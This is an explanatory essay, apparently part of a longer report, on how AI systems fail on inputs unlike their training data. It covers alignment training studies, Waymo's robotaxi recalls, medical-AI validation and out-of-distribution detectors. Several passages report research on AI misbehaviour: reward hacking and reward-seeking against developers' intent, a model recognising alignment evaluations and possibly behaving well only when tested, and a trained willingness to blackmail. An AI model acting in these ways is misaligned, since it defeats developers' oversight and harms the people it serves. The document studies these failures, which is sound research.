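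It also conjectures that networks behave more or less randomly when inputs are very far from their training data, so they are unlikely to pursue a harmful goal there. The CoinRun result doesn't refute this conjecture, but it makes it less reassuring. Moving the coin was a small change, and the agent still acted purposefully and skilfully afterwards. A competent model may do the most harm on inputs that are only slightly unfamiliar, where its abilities still work.

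Tice and colleagues tried teaching good behaviour during pretraining. They hypothesised that a model which reads many stories and articles about AI systems misbehaving comes to expect an "AI assistant" to misbehave, and then misbehaves when acting as one. They trained four models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, changing only the text about AI. Two of them received extra documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems faced high-stakes choices. The systems chose well in one model's documents and badly in the other's. The researchers then gave each model 4,174 scenarios with two possible actions and counted how often it chose the misaligned one.

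| Text about AI in pretraining | Misaligned choices, scenarios covered by the extra documents | Misaligned choices, other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents about misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents about aligned AI | 9% | 6% |

The last column matters most for unseen inputs because the extra documents did not cover those scenarios. The improvement there was about as large as on the covered scenarios. It also persisted after both models were given the same training as assistants. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained with the good examples chose badly 9% of the time on the covered scenarios, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. Adding the documents only during the last tenth of pretraining gave most of the benefit, and average scores on seven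 tests of ability fell by at most four percentage points.

This is good evidence that a small amount of well-chosen text can change behaviour on scenarios it doesn't mention. The shift was modest, though, because one AI model wrote all the questions and each offered a choice between two actions. The test therefore covered new topics in a familiar format. A long task in which nobody lays out the options would be a larger shift.

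After training as an assistant, the model trained on extra documents about misaligned AI behaved better than the one trained on ordinary text, which is also hard to explain. Tice and colleagues suggest that bad behaviour may be easier to train away once a model has learned a clear representation of it. Developers could not have predicted the result from the content of the documents alone.

In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (2026), Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model for good conduct at a later stage, during reinforcement learning. They wrote realistic conversations that test traits such as honesty, openness to correction and concern for human welfare, and mixed a small amount of this data into the ordinary training. The model did better than one given the same amount of training without these conversations on 44 of 53 benchmarks,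 including tests of deception and of reward hacking (getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in how a task is graded).

A model trained on good conduct only in health conversations also improved on tests outside health, and a model trained without any health or science conversations improved on health tests. This suggests that good conduct doesn't have to be learned separately for each subject, so counting the kinds of conversation missing from training overstates the part of the coverage gap that comes from missing subjects.

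In *Beneficial Trait RL*, Samyani and Jozdien (2026) repeated the experiment with open models and their own training data. The main results held for the first model, GPT-OSS-20B, but were much weaker for the others. They suspect that their artificial conversations weren't good enough to teach the newer models much, and that those models had less room to improve. If they are right, the benefit probably depends on the model and the quality of the examples, as well as on their variety.

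### Which dimensions to broaden

Critics of broadening ask which features a developer should vary. In CoinRun this is easy to answer in hindsight, because the coin's position is one visible feature of a simple game. For an AI assistant, nobody has a list of the features that matter, and there are too many combinations to cover. Ten features with two settings each, such as whether the user is an expert or whether anyone will check the result, give 1,024 combinations, and a safety set of 150,000 examples could include about 146 of each. Twenty such features give over a million combinations, and the same set would have only one example for every seven.

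A model may not need to see every combination of features if it learns each feature separately, and the health experiment is evidence that models sometimes do. But models may separate the features differently from how developers would. Suppose developers reward honesty in thousands of varied conversations. Both "be honest" and "be honest when someone can check" fit all of them, because a grader always checks during training. Both rules would still fit if developers varied the subject, language or length of the conversations, just as "get the coin" and "go to the end" would both still fit if developers added more CoinRun levels with the coin at the end.

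A model may also recognise unusual scenarios as artificial. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, reported in March 2025 that the language model Claude Sonnet 3.7 often recognised when it was in an alignment evaluation. If a model can also tell that a training scenario is contrived, it may learn to behave well only in contrived scenarios, and better scores on similar tests would not reveal this.

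Removing bad examples is also difficult because developers don't know which data matter. In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, Engels and Nanda (2026) studied traits that Google's Gemini models pick up when they train on example responses written by another model, the teacher. Two of the traits were confusion about the date and a willingness to blackmail someone in a contrived scenario. For both, they found small sets of prompts where having a different teacher write the responses removed the trait, but deleting the prompts did not. They still don't know which examples, or which properties of the examples, pass the behaviour on. Developers therefore can't yet read a data set and predict the conduct it will produce, though this finding doesn't count against adding good examples.

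### Variety and reward-seeking

More variety in reinforcement learning may also encourage reward-seeking, in which a model works out what its grader will reward and does that. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework that describes the pressures making a trait more or less common in a model during reinforcement learning. The researchers verified the framework in experiments with several training set-ups and models. It predicts that more varied training, with the same total compute, favours strategies that work across many environments, including reward-seeking.

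The limit on computing matters because adding environments leaves less practice in each. A million practice attempts spread over 100 environments allow 10,000 in each, which may be enough to learn methods specific to each one. Spread over 10,000 environments, they allow only 100 each, so a method that works in a single environment gets a hundredth of the practice. All million attempts can still help train a strategy that works everywhere.

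An earlier toy model, in the post *Physics of RL*, works through a related mechanism based on transfer between environments.

1. In each environment, the model sometimes reasons about the reward and sometimes uses a local method without thinking about reward. It has a separate level of skill at each.
2. Whichever approach earns more becomes more common, and the model gets better at the approach it uses more.
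3. Progress in one environment partly carries over to similar ones.
4. If reward-seeking has a head start in skill and carries over at least as well as local methods do, adding environments strengthens it until it dominates.

In this model, a very rare tendency to seek reward can take over if training is varied enough. The rarer the tendency is at the start, the more environments this takes, roughly following a power law. The post describes several of its assumptions as unrealistic, including that improving at one way of doing a task never helps with the other. Commenters pointed out that the model ignores the difficulty of acquiring a skill, and that many strategies that work across environments, such as arithmetic and careful reasoning, are harmless.

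Under this prediction, variety weakens narrow rules such as "run to the end" and strengthens general ones, so its effect on safety depends on which general rule it strengthens. "Do what the developers intended" and "do what the grader rewards" are both general rules. They earn the same reward when the grader is right, but the second earns more when the grader is wrong. Moving the coin favoured the intended goal, but no choice of environments can do the same here while the grader's mistakes remain, because the grader supplies the reward. Developers would have to improve the grader or find a way to shape the model's goals other than by rewarding results.

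Not every reward-seeker would behave badly in new situations. *Physics of RL* notes that a model might work out what a good grader would want and act on that. The danger is greatest when a model believes that its grader and its developers want different things.

Højmark and colleagues used synthetic documents to teach versions of a model, taken from different points in its reinforcement learning, that the grader would reward one thing while users or developers wanted another. Later versions showed a stronger preference for satisfying the grader. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026), a student on an AI safety course, tried to replicate this with the open model Olmo 3 but did not find the effect. Reinforcement learning can therefore lead to reward-seeking, but does not always do so.

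Both studies compared models with more and less reinforcement learning, so neither isolates the effect of variety. *Physics of RL* proposes an experiment that would. Researchers would first train a language model to reason about reward some of the time, then train some copies of it with reinforcement learning on a small set of environments and others on a large set. If the theory is right, reward-seeking should be able to become dominant from a weaker initial tendency in the copies trained on more environments.

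## Rare inputs in robotaxis and hospitals

The third step of the safety argument is that errors on unseen inputs do harm. How much harm a rare error does depends on how widely people use the system and on what an error costs. The expected harm over a period is

H = N × q × e × s,

where N is the number of uses, q is the share of uses that involve the rare kind of input, e is the chance that the system gets such an input wrong, and s is the average harm from one error. A smaller training set tends to raise e, and a distribution shift can raise q. The operator controls N by deciding how widely to use the system.

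In a hypothetical fleet, 4,000 robotaxis each make 20 trips a day. If a car meets a school bus with its stop arm out on one trip in 200, the fleet has 400 such encounters a day. A fault that makes the cars drive on in 1% of these cases leads to four illegal passes a day, or 720 in a 180-day school year. If one illegal pass in 10,000 kills a child, the fault causes about 0.07 deaths a year, or one every 14 years. With 20,000 cars, it causes one about every three years, although each car is no more dangerous than before.

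Every car in such a fleet runs much the same software, so the errors also come in clusters. Suppose 1,000 people drive toward a closed lane each night, and each has a 1% chance of entering it. About ten will do so on a typical night, and almost never more than 25. If 1,000 identical cars replace them, and one closure in 100 triggers a fault in their software, all 1,000 cars will enter the lane on one night in 100 and none will on the others. The average is still ten a night, but a road crew can cope with ten stray cars more easily than with a thousand. Real cars approach a closure at different times and from different angles, so their errors are less uniform than this.

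### Waymo's recalls

Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, filed at least five recalls between December 2025 and November 2026. A recall is a formal notice of a safety defect, and the repair is often a software update that Waymo can send to its cars remotely. Manufacturers write the recall reports they submit to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, so the explanations in these reports are Waymo's own.

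| Filed | Vehicles | What the cars did | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 10, 2025 | 3,067 | Drove on while a school bus still had its lights flashing or its stop arm out | Software update |
| May 6, 2026 | 3,791 | Slowed but did not stop for flooded lanes on faster roads | Limits on where and when cars operate, with a final remedy still in development |
| June 17, 2026 | 3,871 | Entered freeway construction zones and drove through them at speed | Software update and changes to operations |
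| November 19, 2026 | 4,488 | Entered closed freeway lanes and kept driving | No freeway driving, with a final remedy still in development |
| November 19, 2026 | 4,488 | Did not stay stopped for an officer's hand signals | Software update |

Each recall covers only cars with the affected software or abilities, so the vehicle counts don't reliably track fleet growth. The June recall, for example, covers only cars that could drive on freeways without a driver. Press reports also disagree about the vehicle count for the November recalls. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, gives 4,488 and describes the recall documents, while The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* mentions a report of 3,871. The June filing has the same number, so that report may have repeated an old figure.

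### School buses

A software change caused the school-bus fault. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the cars already had a feature to keep them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated August 20, 2025, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the software predicts what other road users will do. After that, a car that had stopped for a school bus, or was about to, sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle and drove on to clear the path.

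Waymo's monitoring found the first known case on September 22. The company linked 12 traffic citations to the fault, all between September 25 and November 14, and reported no collisions. NHTSA opened an investigation on October 17 in response to media reports, according to its *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). Waymo sent out a fix between November 5 and November 17. The shared software that had spread the fault also allowed Waymo to update every affected car within two weeks.

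Waymo's cars kept passing school buses after the update. On November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 vehicles to assess whether the remedy was adequate. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents known to the regulator happened after Waymo said the fix was complete.

The fix may still have reduced the rate of incidents, because the faulty release was in wide use for about two months before the repair and the period afterwards was much longer. If there had been 20 incidents in those two months and 30 in the next eight months of school, most would have come after the fix, yet the monthly rate would have fallen from ten to fewer than four. Outsiders cannot do this calculation with the real figures because NHTSA keeps the total confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo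 School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

The most detailed public record comes from Austin, Texas, where the school district has cameras on all 519 buses. By mid-January 2026 the district had counted 24 violations by Waymo cars, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. Later press reports give 19, perhaps from an earlier count. On November 20 the district's lawyer complained of five violations since Waymo's November 5 letter about the update. Some of the cars involved may not have had the update yet, since it didn't reach the whole fleet until November 17.

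Human drivers in Austin illegally pass stopped school buses a little over 7,000 times a year. If about half of those passes happened between August and mid-January, Waymo's 24 illegal passes in that period were roughly 0.7% of the total. Waymo's cars did worse than the average driver if they made up less than 0.7% of the traffic around school buses, but the district's figures do not include that share.

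In early December the district lent Waymo its parking lot and seven school buses from different manufacturers. Waymo ran tests there with two cars for four hours. Afterwards, according to the district's head of transportation, Waymo cars still committed "another two or three violations". Four hours in one parking lot provide many views of a few buses but little variety in streets, traffic and light. Waymo did not explain how it used the recordings from the tests, so the outcome doesn't show whether more training data would have helped.

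At least one later case had a different cause. The National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes an incident on January 12, 2026.

1. An empty Waymo car travelling towards a stopped school bus was the first vehicle to stop for it.
2. The software sent a question to a human assistant in Michigan, asking whether this was a school bus with active signals.
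3. The assistant answered "No", although the bus's red lights were flashing and its two stop arms were out.
4. The car drove past the bus while children were boarding.

Five vehicles with human drivers also passed the bus, and nobody crashed. The software stopped and requested help, as a cautious system should, and the person who answered made the error. More pictures of school buses in the training set would have prevented that error only if the software had then not needed help.

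Waymo told reporters in November 2026 that it had received no citations since March. That is encouraging, but few school buses run during the summer holidays, and a violation leads to a citation only if someone records it and acts on it.

### Flooded roads

On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) states that the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down, and kept driving. Slowing down was not enough, because a car that enters deep water can lose control even at low speed.

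Waymo restricted its cars the same day, using weather-related controls and map changes to keep them away from faster roads where flooding was likely. This reduces q, the share of trips that encounter deep water, but leaves e unchanged, because a car that encountered a flood would still respond the same way. The company was still working on a final remedy when it filed the recall, and NHTSA told it to submit an amended report once it could describe one.

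### Freeway construction zones

The freeway recall followed two clusters of incidents. In Phoenix, one car on April 11, 2026, and five on April 19 drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) states that the cars "did not recognize" the signs. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how it tracks and responds to planned closures.

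On May 18, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed lane. Waymo said its software gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. The measures taken after Phoenix had not prevented this, and Waymo restricted freeway driving again.

The software update began on June 16 and reached every driverless car by June 29. According to the amended report that Waymo sent to NHTSA on July 2, the update improved how cars recognize construction zones, gave those zones more weight relative to other hazards, and made a car slow down when it might be inside one. Waymo also made it easier for remote staff to help a car that had entered a zone. It resumed freeway driving on June 25.

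The behaviour returned within months. Citing the November recall documents, Rivers reports eight incidents in closed lanes between October 1 and November 6 and three more on November 9. On November 10, a Waymo car briefly drove onto the shoulder while trying to overtake police who were slowing traffic with a rolling roadblock.

The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) then barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. The ban took effect in the second week of November (Kelety, 2026, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*). The DMV called the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety", saying they had repeatedly entered zones where people were working. Waymo stopped driving on freeways nationwide, and on November 19 it filed the closed-lane recall.

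The other recall Waymo filed that day concerned people directing traffic. According to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), it followed a collision in which a car obeyed an officer's directions until something temporarily blocked the officer from view. Waymo finished updating the software on November 6, before it filed the recall.

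### A good average with dangerous exceptions

Waymo says its cars are involved in 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo's chief safety officer also cited 12 times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians when the company announced the school-bus recall. Even if the company's own comparisons are correct, its cars could still have serious faults in rare situations.

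Suppose a fraction f of all miles involves some unusual situation, such as a closed lane. On those miles the robotaxi has k times as many serious crashes as a human driver, and on all other miles it has r times as many. To keep the sum simple, assume that the human crash rate is the same everywhere. The robotaxi's overall rate, relative to a human's, is then

(1 − f) × r + f × k.

If an unusual situation, such as road works, makes up one mile in 10,000, a robotaxi could be 100 times as dangerous as a human driver in that situation and still have 95% fewer serious crashes overall. Relative to a human crash rate of 1, the rare miles would contribute 0.01 and the ordinary miles 0.04. If road works then spread to one mile in 100, the same software would have a relative rate of about 1.04, slightly worse than a human driver.

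Crash statistics also leave out dangerous behaviour that happens not to cause a crash. None of the 11 closed-lane incidents in October and November caused a collision, so they don't count against the 95% figure. But even if each had an independent one in ten chance of causing a collision, there would be a 31% chance that none of the 11 did. A regulator that waited for crashes might not learn about the risk until workers had been hurt.

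An individual crash can also be severe even when the average is low. On January 23, 2026, a Waymo car struck a child who ran into the street from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica, California. Waymo told NHTSA that the child had minor injuries. NHTSA's summary doesn't attribute the crash to an unfamiliar input, and a human driver might have hit the child too. But the crash shows why an error near a school can do far more harm than the average error.

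### What the recalls show about training data

The recall reports describe what the cars did and sometimes which part of the software was responsible, but not what was in the training data. They therefore don't show that Waymo had too few examples of school buses, floods and road works.

In the school-bus case, the cars had usually begun to stop, so the software had identified the bus. A change to its predictions then created a conflict between two sensible aims, waiting for the bus and keeping out of its way. The car on the flooded road also detected the hazard but responded badly. Only the construction-zone reports describe a failure of recognition, and even there the training data may have included many closed ramps, in which case the software missed these for some reason other than rarity.

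A shortage of data could still have contributed. Stopped buses and cars that block buses are both common, but a stopped bus that the software wrongly predicts is about to move may be rare, as may an officer who disappears from view halfway through directing a car. Such combinations are easy to miss in training and testing, even when the data contain many examples of each part.

The evidence therefore supports the third step of the argument better than the second. It shows that faults in uncommon situations can affect a whole fleet and create danger even when the average record is good. To show that more examples would have prevented those faults, someone would have to retrain the same software with more data and compare the results, as researchers have done in medicine.

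### Patients unlike those in the training set

Developers of medical AI often have little data because there are few patients. The European Union counts a disease as rare if it affects no more than one person in 2,000. If a hospital treated 20,000 people a year, and they had diseases at the same rates as the general population, it would see at most about ten patients a year with any one rare disease.

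Ten patients are also too few to test a model properly. If it recognises the disease in eight of them, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate runs from about 44% to 97%. Hospitals can pool their patient data, but their scanners, laboratories and ways of recording a diagnosis may differ. Researchers therefore use external validation, testing a model on patients from places that supplied none of its training data.

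Researchers studying skin cancer have changed the data and measured the effect. In *Disparities in dermatology AI performance on a diverse, curated clinical image set* (2022), Daneshjou, Vodrahalli and colleagues assembled 656 photographs of skin conditions, each with a laboratory-confirmed diagnosis. They chose the photographs to include uncommon diseases and a wide range of skin tones, with a little over 200 images each of the lightest and darkest skin.

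They then tested three existing programs that separate cancerous from harmless conditions. They measured each program's area under the curve (AUC), the chance that it scores a randomly chosen cancer higher than a randomly chosen harmless condition. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The programs' AUCs were roughly a third lower than in their original tests, and they did worse on dark skin and uncommon diseases. Missing a cancer can delay treatment, so the patients least represented in the data bore more of the risk.

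When the researchers trained the programs further on some of the new images, the performance gap between light and dark skin closed. This is much better evidence about cause than a recall report, because the researchers changed the data and kept the same programs. But each skin-tone group contained only about 50 cancers, so a detection rate of 50% in one group would have a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. Dermatologists who viewed the same photographs also did worse on dark skin and uncommon diseases, which suggests that some of these cases were harder to judge from a photograph, or that doctors too had seen too few of them.

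A large training set can also fail to represent a new hospital. Epic used about 405,000 patient encounters to build the sepsis model whose alerts rose sharply at the start of the pandemic, but these encounters came from only three health systems. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan's medical centre.

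Epic had reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83, but at Michigan it was 0.63. At the alert threshold the researchers examined, the model missed 1,709 of 2,552 patients with sepsis (67%), yet it raised an alert in 18% of all stays. Only about one alert in eight was for a patient who had sepsis.

Sepsis occurred in 7% of these stays, so the unfamiliar input was the hospital rather than the disease. The model's training data came from three health systems, which offer little variety however many patients each one supplies. The researchers also defined sepsis differently from Epic, which may explain part of the drop.

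### Many uses or few examples

The parts of the expected-harm formula have different weights for robotaxis and hospitals. The table compares two hypothetical cases: the school-bus fault described earlier, and a rare cancer in a scan read by a medical program.

| | Robotaxi fleet | Scan-reading program |
|---|---|---|
| Uses per year | 14.4 million trips | 100,000 scans |
| Uses that involve the rare input | 72,000 | 100 |
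| Chance of an error on that input | 1% | 20% |
| Errors per year | 720 | 20 |
| Chance that an error kills someone | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 |
| Expected deaths per year | 0.07 | 2 |

The robotaxi fleet makes 36 times as many errors as the scan-reading program, but the program causes almost 30 times as many deaths. We can't draw conclusions about real robotaxis or hospitals from these totals, since other assumptions would reverse them. The example shows why the two systems can't share one acceptable error rate, and why a developer who counts only errors may work on the wrong fault.

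The two fields also differ in what their operators can measure. The operator of a fleet with 72,000 encounters a year can estimate its error rate at school buses quite precisely if it notices the errors. It will learn almost nothing directly about deaths, because it expects only one every 14 years. In the hospital program, each error is serious, but a hundred cases spread over twenty hospitals give each hospital only five. If the program misses two of those five patients, the hospital's staff cannot tell whether the program is unreliable or the misses were due to chance.

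Errors on the road are often easier to notice as well. Cameras on Austin's buses recorded illegal passes whether or not Waymo's own monitoring did, and drivers or road crews can report a car among the cones. A missed cancer may be found only months later, after the patient's symptoms have worsened, and perhaps at a different hospital. By then the doctors may have no reason to connect it with the program's original reading, so the program can keep making the same mistake.

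## Detecting inputs unlike the training data

The fourth step of the safety argument is that nobody catches the errors in time. A system could catch some of them if it recognised unfamiliar inputs and raised an alarm before acting on them. In *Foundations of Safety-Aware Learning in the Wild*, Li and Zhu (2025) give the example of a driving model that fails to do this. It labels an unknown object a billboard with 95% confidence, and so treats it as safe to drive past.

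Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of identifying inputs that were not drawn from the training distribution. A detector computes a score S(x) for each input x, accepts the input if the score is at or above a threshold, and flags it as OOD otherwise. Developers usually have to choose the threshold without examples of the OOD inputs the system will receive. Most detectors use an already trained classifier without changing it.

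### Four scores

Suppose the driving model has three classes: car, pedestrian and billboard. For each image, its last layer computes a number f_k, called a logit, for each class k. The softmax formula, p_k = e^(f_k) / Σ e^(f_j), turns the logits into probabilities. The figures in the following examples are invented.

**Highest class probability.** Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed this score in 2016:

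S(x) = max p_k.

If the unknown object has logits of 1 for car, 0 for pedestrian and 4.3 for billboard, its score is 0.95. The score can reveal an unfamiliar image only if the classifier gives no class a high probability. It fails here because the object looks much more like a billboard than like a car or a pedestrian.

**Energy score.** This score dates from 2020 and also uses the overall size of the logits:

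S(x) = log Σ e^(f_k).

A real billboard with logits of 7, 6 and 10.3 also gets a probability of 95%, because the differences between its logits are the same. But its energy score is 10.35, while the unknown object's is 4.35, so a threshold of 8 separates them. This relies on unfamiliar images providing weak evidence for every class. An unfamiliar object with a large, bright rectangular surface might provide strong evidence for "billboard" and score above the threshold.

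**Mahalanobis distance.** This score, which researchers brought to neural networks in 2018, uses the model's features, the numbers it computes just before the logits. Developers calculate the average features μ_c of each class c and a covariance matrix Σ, which describes how the features spread and vary together. For an image with features z,

S(x) = −min over c of (z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c).

This is the squared distance to the nearest class, measured in units of the usual spread, with a minus sign so that familiar images score higher. Suppose billboards have average features (8, 1), with standard deviations of 2 and 0.5 and no correlation. A real billboard at (11, 1.5) has a squared distance of (3/2)² + (0.5/0.5)² = 3.25. The unknown object at (10, 4) has a squared distance of (2/2)² + (3/0.5)² = 37, and the detector flags it. The score relies on each class forming a roughly elliptical cloud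 and on OOD inputs falling outside all the clouds. If the model never learned a feature that distinguishes the object from the known classes, the object will fall inside one of them.

**Ensemble disagreement.** Developers train several models on resampled versions of the same data and measure the variance of their predictions. If five models give the unknown object billboard probabilities of 0.95, 0.90, 0.60, 0.35 and 0.20, the variance is 0.087. For a real billboard, they might all give probabilities between 0.94 and 0.96, so the variance would be close to zero. This approach assumes that the models disagree wherever they had little relevant training data, so it fails when they have all learned the same wrong rule. *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) also cautions that disagreement is not by itself a calibrated probability.

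### Benchmark results

Researchers test a detector by mixing ordinary test images with images from another collection. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), an introduction to the field, distinguishes "near" collections, which resemble the training data, from "far" ones, which are plainly different. One common measure is the AUC, which was also used for the skin-cancer programs. Here it is the chance that a random ordinary image scores higher than a random OOD one. Another is the miss rate, the share of OOD images that the detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of ordinary images. A detector that flagged 5% of all images at random would have a miss rate of 95%.

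*Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026) reports miss rates for ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, on collections of images far from the training data. The ordinary images come from ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes.

| Score | Textures | iNaturalist (plants and animals) | Average of three collections |
|---|---|---|---|
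| Highest class probability | 61% | 43% | 51% |
| Energy | 46% | 31% | 38% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 43% | 74% | 63% |

Mahalanobis distance was the best of the three scores on textures and by far the worst on iNaturalist, so a developer who had tested only on textures would have chosen the wrong score for plants and animals.

Newer detectors use models trained on both images and text, so they can also compare a picture with the names of things outside the known classes. One such method, in *Vision Also You Need* (2026), had an average miss rate of 4.33% on far collections. Near collections remain difficult. A detector in *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) missed 18% of texture images but 61% of the images in NINCO, a near collection.

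Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026), in *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, made a harder test from ImageNet's labelling mistakes. They found 655 validation images of objects that belong to none of the 1,000 classes, such as a Denison barb, a fish that had been labelled "electric ray". Every combination of model and detector missed at least 51%. Among ordinary classifiers, the best of 21 detectors missed 64.4% with the best model and 80.2% with the worst.

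In earlier benchmarks the OOD images came from other sources, so a detector could rely on differences in style instead of recognising a new object. The new test removes most of those differences. It is also harder than everyday use, because every image had already misled a human labeller. The true difficulty of near cases probably lies between that of the earlier benchmarks and that of the new test.

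Making a classifier more accurate doesn't always make OOD inputs easier to detect. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) tested 21 detectors on 56 versions of ResNet-50 that differed only in how they were trained. Detection improved with accuracy up to about 76%, the accuracy of the standard version, and then declined slightly. Some training methods that raise accuracy, such as blending two images into one, bring the features closer together, so ordinary and OOD images overlap more. No detector was best for every version.

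### Answering a different question

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that these failures have a common cause, which is that the methods measure something other than whether the input came from a different distribution. The highest class probability measures whether the model is unsure which known label to assign, and Mahalanobis distance measures whether the model's features are unusual.

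A classifier's uncertainty is not a reliable sign that an input is unlike its training data. Many ImageNet photographs are ordinary inputs but show several objects, so a classifier is rightly unsure which label to give them. Li and colleagues found that scores based on the logits separated these photographs from OOD images with an AUC of only about 0.6. A classifier can also be confident about an object it has never seen. Across 14 models, logit-based scores had an average miss rate of over 60%.

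Detection methods that use a network's features can also fail when training didn't require the network to learn the relevant features. Li and colleagues trained a network to tell airplanes, cats and trucks apart, then showed it dogs. The task didn't require separating dogs from cats, and the two overlapped almost completely in the network's features. Using Mahalanobis distance to detect the dogs gave an AUC of 0.537, barely better than guessing.

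Researchers trained a simple linear classifier on the features of both ordinary and out-of-distribution (OOD) images to find out how much information the features contain. A real developer could not do this in advance. Even with features from a very large model, the classifier's AUC stayed below 0.95 on a collection of OOD images similar to the ordinary ones, though a more flexible classifier might have done better. The usual detectors did worse, largely because they gave weight to irrelevant features. The most useful features for detecting one OOD collection were often the wrong ones for another.

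Li and colleagues also tested remedies. Training a model to be unsure about a set of outliers improved detection on most collections of new objects, but it reduced accuracy on altered images of known objects by over 10%. Adding an "anything else" class worked only when the OOD examples in training resembled those in the test. For example, a network trained to tell keyboards from porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as "anything else", recognised bottles and cans as OOD but not hamsters and mice.

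The probability that an input x is out-of-distribution (OOD) depends on the ratio p(x | OOD) / p(x), where p(x) is the probability density of ordinary inputs. The training data can be used to estimate only p(x), which is not enough to determine whether x is OOD. A rare but valid input has a low p(x), but its ratio may also be low.

The criticism matters less if the aim is to predict errors. A developer mainly needs to know whether the model will be wrong, and uncertainty about the label is relevant to that. An ambiguous ordinary photograph may deserve a human's attention as much as an out-of-distribution one. But this defence doesn't cover confident mistakes on new objects, where the model is bound to be wrong because the right label isn't among its options.

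### Limits on what a detector can learn

Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, asked whether any algorithm can learn to detect OOD inputs from ordinary examples alone. They call detection learnable if, as the training set grows, the algorithm's risk approaches the lowest risk that any available classifier could achieve, for every combination of ordinary and OOD distributions under consideration. If α is the share of OOD inputs, the risk of a classifier h is

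R(h) = (1 − α) × R_in(h) + α × R_out(h),

where R_in is its average loss on ordinary inputs and R_out its average loss on OOD inputs. The algorithm doesn't know α, so a single classifier has to be close to the best on both parts at once.

If the distributions of ordinary and out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs overlap, no algorithm can learn from the training data alone to make the right choice in every situation. Suppose an image could come from either distribution, and images like it make up 1% of ordinary inputs and 10% of OOD inputs. If one input in 10,000 is OOD, nearly all such images are ordinary and the detector should accept them. If half of all inputs are OOD, ten of every eleven such images are OOD and the detector should flag them. The training data are the same in both situations, so no algorithm can make the right choice in both.

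Fang and colleagues proved that detection can be unlearnable even without overlap. Classifiers with limited flexibility cannot draw a boundary around every possible set of ordinary inputs, so in some cases they must flag some ordinary inputs or accept some OOD ones. The best compromise again depends on α. In an extended paper, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), they proved similar results for the AUC, which doesn't depend on α, so switching to that measure doesn't remove the problem.

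They also found conditions under which detection is learnable, including cases where OOD images clearly differ from ordinary ones in both content and style. This fits the better benchmark results on far collections. They conclude that developers shouldn't expect one algorithm to work everywhere.

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, consider the earlier theory too pessimistic. They distinguish uniform learnability, where the same number of examples must be enough in every case, from non-uniform learnability, where the number can vary. Several of the earlier negative results become positive under non-uniform learnability. Some amount of data may therefore be enough for a particular problem, but a developer may be unable to tell in advance how much.

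### False alarms when OOD inputs are rare

Even an excellent detector produces mostly false alarms if OOD inputs are rare. Let π be the share of inputs that are OOD, t the share of these that the detector catches, and f the share of ordinary inputs that it wrongly flags. The share of alarms that are true is

πt / (πt + (1 − π)f).

Suppose one input in 10,000 is OOD, and a detector catches 95% of OOD inputs and wrongly flags 5% of the others. For every 10,000 inputs, it will raise an average of 0.95 true alarms and about 500 false ones, so about one alarm in 527 will be true. This detector is nearly as good as the one with a 4.33% miss rate on far collections. On the images of Rozumnyi and colleagues, the best ordinary classifier had a miss rate of 64.4%. At that miss rate and the same false alarm rate, about one alarm in 1,400 would be true.

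If the hypothetical fleet of 4,000 robotaxis scored just one image on each of its 80,000 daily trips, the detector would raise about 4,000 false alarms and seven or eight true ones a day. For half of all alarms to be true, the detector could flag at most about one in 10,500 ordinary inputs while still catching 95% of the OOD ones. To be 95% confident of a false-alarm rate that low, developers would need to test about 32,000 ordinary inputs without a false alarm.

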